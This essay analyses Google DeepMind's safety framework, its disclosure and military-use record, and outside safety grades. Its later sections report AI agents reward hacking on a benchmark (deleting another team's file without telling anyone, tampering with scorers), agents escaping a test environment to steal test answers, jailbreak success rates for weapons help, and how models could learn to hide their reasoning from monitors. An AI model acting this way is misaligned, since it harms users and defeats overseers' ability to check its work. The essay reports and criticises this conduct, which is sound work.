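Google DeepMind published the latest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. It sets "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. For each threshold, it recommends a level of security against theft, because a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards.

| Danger | What a model at the threshold can do | Recommended security |
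|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Help people with low or medium resources do severe additional harm | Level 2+ |
| Cyberattack | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm | Level 2+ |
| Manipulation | Substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe results | Level 2+ |
| Faster AI research | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with its historical rate | Level 3 |
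| Automated AI research | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

The levels follow a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Google added level 2+ to deal with dishonest employees and well-funded criminals. At level 4, a company might also isolate the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and strengthen the data centres that hold them.

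Suppose Google has trained a model that may be able to help with biological weapons. Before first releasing it outside the company, staff test how close it is to the critical threshold, and try to give it the tools and extra computing power that users might add. They also set a slightly lower alert threshold, so that a later version doesn't reach the critical one unnoticed between tests. If the model reaches the alert threshold, they draw up a response plan, which might include training it to refuse dangerous requests, checking users' identities and watching for suspicious accounts. If it has reached the critical threshold, they must also write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body then decides whether to allow the release.

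In April 2026 Google added lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe. A model reaches one of them when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. Google would then reassess the risk periodically, including from using the model inside the company.

The framework therefore covers some of what Hassabis's proposed Standards Body would miss. Employees need approval before using an unreleased model to automate AI research if it has reached one of the relevant thresholds. But the only fixed deadline for a full assessment is the first release outside the company. Google can also keep developing a model whose other safeguards are inadequate, as long as it judges that the weights are secure.

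An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the April version an improvement, mainly because of the lower thresholds and tighter security. It criticised the new governance section as thin and said the framework still relied on Google's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. The governance section is a single paragraph and doesn't name anyone who can stop a release.

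The thresholds are also vague. Google gives no figure for how much AI progress must speed up to count as "substantial". Hassabis said in May 2026 that coding agents had made engineers much more productive, so people inside the company could reasonably disagree about whether it had already reached that threshold.

### What if rivals do less?

Several clauses let Google take its competitors' behaviour into account. Google writes in the overview that some safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It can also accept less than the recommended security if its measures "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models with similar capabilities". When it decides whether to release a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, it can consider what other companies' models already do.

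This makes some sense. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and four of them have level 2 security while Google has level 4. A gang that can defeat level 2 will steal a model from one of the other four. Google will have spent a lot of money and slowed its researchers' work, and the public will be hardly any safer.

In a race, though, the same reasoning can lower everyone's standards. Google recommends level 4 for a model that can automate AI research. If a rival builds such a model first and protects it only to level 2, Google can argue that level 2 is enough. A third company with the same policy can then point to both of them. All three end up at level 2, and neither Google nor the third company has broken its own rules. If all three had started at level 4, the policy would have given nobody a new excuse to go lower, so a lot depends on how careful the first company is.

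The clause also does more to excuse weak security than to require strong security. Google does not promise to adopt level 4 if its rivals do. It could no longer justify a lower level by saying that it matches theirs, but the clause gives that only as an example of how Google might find its security adequate, which leaves room for other justifications. A conditional promise that worked in both directions would name the rivals and commit Google to reaching level 4 within, for example, six months of their doing so.

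The clause on releases has a similar problem. Google argues that its own release adds little risk if a rival's model is just as capable and has few safeguards. That is true in the extreme case. But if an attacker has an independent 20% chance of getting past the safeguards on each company's model, releasing the second model raises the attacker's chance of success from 20% to 36%. Google's argument works only when a competitor has been much more careless, so the most careless company decides how much risk the others may treat as normal.

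At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and other developers promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds they had set. The framework does not openly contradict that promise. But Google decides which risks are acceptable, and it now takes its rivals' actions into account when it does.

Google's competitors have moved in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold, and that some had made their pledges depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

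Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's head of AGI alignment and safety, told Rob Wiblin on a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he was not enthusiastic about companies making firm safety commitments in response to public or political pressure. He was speaking for himself. There is a reasonable case for flexibility, because a test that seems important this year may be useless in two years. But if a company can revise every promise, outsiders can't rely on any of them, including rivals deciding whether to slow down.

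### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing the results of its safety tests. On 16 April it published a short model card, a document that describes a model and its testing, and later that month it gave more detail on dangerous capabilities. Google said the card was delayed because the March version was experimental, and that it would publish the card when the model was generally available.

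At the end of August, 60 British legislators signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul, which included being open about its safety work. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, organised the letter. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks, some of them by the UK's AI Security Institute.

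Google's first defence is weak because the public was already using the model, and calling it experimental did not make it safer. The second does not address the legislators' complaint, which was about what Google had published and when. However, the delay lasted only weeks, and nobody has shown that the model was dangerous.

The episode matters more as evidence of Google's priorities than for any harm it did. If Google had finished the tests by 25 March, it could have published the results that day without giving its rivals anything useful, so it is hard to see how competition explains the delay. If it had not finished them, it released the model too early, which competition could explain.

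### The weapons pledge

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published a set of AI principles. They listed things Google would not build, including weapons and any surveillance tools that violated international norms. Google removed that list on 4 February 2025.

Hassabis and Manyika defended the new principles in a post on Google's blog the same day. They wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that would support national security, among other goals. Google retained more general promises about human oversight, international law and human rights.

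Google published the second version of the Frontier Safety Framework, which expanded its rules on dangerous models, on the same day it dropped an absolute rule about what it would build. Hassabis gave his Paris warning about racing to AGI the following week.

Their argument has some force. Democratic governments will use AI for defence whether or not Google helps them, and some of that work, such as protecting hospitals from hackers, is easy to support. But Hassabis and Manyika cited the race between countries as a reason to drop a restriction, and Hassabis had said that this kind of pressure was what made a race dangerous. He had also made a ban on military uses a condition of selling DeepMind to Google.

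Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, like Google, reversed bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers listed military AI as an emerging harm. Anthropic later refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The reviewers still criticised some of Anthropic's military work, but its refusal shows that a frontier lab can keep some firm limits, lose business because of them and keep competing.

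### Safety grades

The same index is the broadest outside comparison of the companies' safety practices. Seven experts in AI and its governance graded nine companies in six areas, using public documents, test results and a survey that Google DeepMind answered. They considered 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

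| Area | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | C | C | B- |
| Safety frameworks | C | C+ | B- |
| Existential safety | D | D+ | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | C- | C | B |
| Information sharing | B- | B- | B+ |
| Overall | C | C | C+ |

Google DeepMind came third, with the same overall grade as in the previous edition, in winter 2025. It had already dropped behind OpenAI in July 2025, according to the institute's announcement, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). The reviewers praised its watermarks for AI-generated content and the wider scope of its framework. They wanted measurable thresholds, independent audits and an executive responsible for risk, and said it was unclear who could halt a release without the approval of the company's leaders.

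They also found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. This is the most direct outside criticism of the gap between Google's words and its conduct. The institute isn't neutral about a slowdown, since it published the 2023 letter that Hassabis refused to sign. An independent panel did the grading, but the institute chose the panel and the indicators.

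The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company with careful staff and poor documents could get a lower grade than it deserves. They also can't show how Google would behave without competitors. But competition does not prevent a company from documenting who can stop a release. Anthropic sells to many of the same customers and faces the same rivals, and it got a B for governance while Google got a C-.

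### How often Gemini cheats

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests models directly. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Tampering with the program that scores the work also counts as cheating.

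Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments, running each version of a scenario five times. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 20, cheated in 0.8%. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, another Google model that Gray Swan tested in November, cheated in 18.6%. The worst was Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's range of faster and cheaper models, at 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places.

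These differences are large, but 25 scenarios are a small sample of what agents do. A model could score 8% by cheating every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23, or occasionally in all of them. Customers would experience those two models very differently. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass.

AI models that cheat can do worse things than delete a file. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. In research published the following month, Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways.

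Gray Swan also measures how easily people can trick models into helping with weapons. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, the rates were 6.2% and 2.9%. An attacker can try more than once, so even a model with a low rate is far from fully protected.

These results are limited evidence about the effects of racing. OpenAI was racing at least as hard as Google, and its model cheated least. Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, though the company built all of them under heavy competitive pressure. Businesses don't want agents that delete their files, so in this case competition may even reward the safer developer. The results do show that Google was behind its best rivals on a kind of safety that customers care about. They would be stronger evidence about racing if we knew whether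 Google had found the problem in Gemini 3.8 Flash before release, and whether anyone had asked for more time to fix it.

### Research and the DeepMind Institute

Google DeepMind has also published a good deal of safety research that its rivals can use. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why the company's interpretability team, which tries to understand what happens inside neural networks, had changed direction. The team had moved from trying to work out in full how networks function to problems it thought directly important for making AGI go well, with regular tests of whether its methods helped. Earlier that year, it had reported that a popular technique performed worse than simpler ones on a practical task. Publishing this result was generous because it could keep rivals from wasting time on the technique, although researchers at the company said it held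 back unflattering results about Gemini.

Some of the research depends on cooperation between competitors. Current models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI can read it and may notice if the model is planning to deceive someone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described this as a new but fragile opportunity for safety. Legg and Dragan co-wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

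Developers could easily lose the ability to read their models' reasoning. They might find that models work better or cost less to run when they reason in long strings of numbers that nobody can read. If this made a model 20% cheaper to run, a company that kept its models' reasoning readable would have to charge more than a rival that didn't, or accept lower profits. A company could also lose the readable reasoning by accident, if it trained a model to write thoughts that looked harmless and the model learned to hide the others.

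In "The case for reasoning transparency", their DeepMind Institute essay criticising OpenAI over GPT-6 Astra, Shah and Dragan argued for keeping models' reasoning readable. Google gives chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of a safeguard for high-risk work inside the company, and this safeguard would be of little use if Gemini stopped reasoning in readable text. But the April framework does not commit Google to keeping Gemini's reasoning readable. Google could make the essay's argument company policy by adding that commitment and a test for it, without waiting for OpenAI.

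The institute also publishes on wider questions. Its other early essays include a review of eleven economic policies for a world with AGI, by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, and Stephen Cave's case for a cautious utopianism. Legg is the managing editor, and Constantin reported that the launch essay promised contributors who "will not always agree". That is a sign of openness, since companies don't usually invite disagreement on their own websites.

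The institute also reprinted Hassabis's July essay on the Standards Body, so its disclaimer that essays are not Google's official view covers that proposal. Google is helping to set up a joint standards authority, but readers can't assume the company supports compulsory tests or a coordinated slowdown.

### Why do the words and the conduct differ?

Google's leaders may mean their warnings but feel that their rivals leave them little choice except to race. If so, we would expect Google to take precautions that barely slow it down, and to take more when its rivals do. It gave away AlphaFold's predictions and published safety research, but it did not publish a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro on time. Its response to restraint by rivals only became testable in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI delayed some of their training. If Google matches one of their measures, that will be good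 evidence that competition had kept it from being more careful. This explanation will look much weaker if Google uses the delays to catch up and offers nothing in return.

Google objected to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. This counts against the more cynical explanation that Google wants rules because it can afford them more easily than start-ups can, since a company with that motive should have liked the bill. The objection suggests that Google did not want many binding rules at all, which fits the reviewers' complaint about its positions on legislation. The most useful evidence would be Google's position on a rule that cost it more than its rivals, such as testing fees based on a company's total revenue, because self-interest would not easily explain support for such a rule.

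The gap might also exist because Hassabis never had enough power over Google. DeepMind's founders failed to win legal independence through Project Mario, and he has not run the laboratory since the August 2026 reorganisation. If this explanation is right, Google's conduct should match his warnings most closely on matters DeepMind controlled, such as scientific research, and least on matters Google's top management controlled, such as lobbying. The record fits this fairly well, with two exceptions. Hassabis was in charge when DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and he put his name to the defence of dropping the weapons pledge. Executives sometimes defend decisions in public that they opposed in private, so internal messages from early 2025 would be better evidence than anything he has said since. If Google becomes less careful without him in charge, that would also support this explanation.

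Competition probably explains most of the large decisions, including those to build a commercial chatbot and to let security depend on what rivals do. Hassabis's limited power helps explain why Google's lobbying does not match his speeches. Neither is a good excuse for the omissions that Google could have avoided without falling behind in the race. It could have published the Gemini 2.5 Pro results on the day of the release, said who can stop a launch, and promised to raise its security when its rivals raise theirs.
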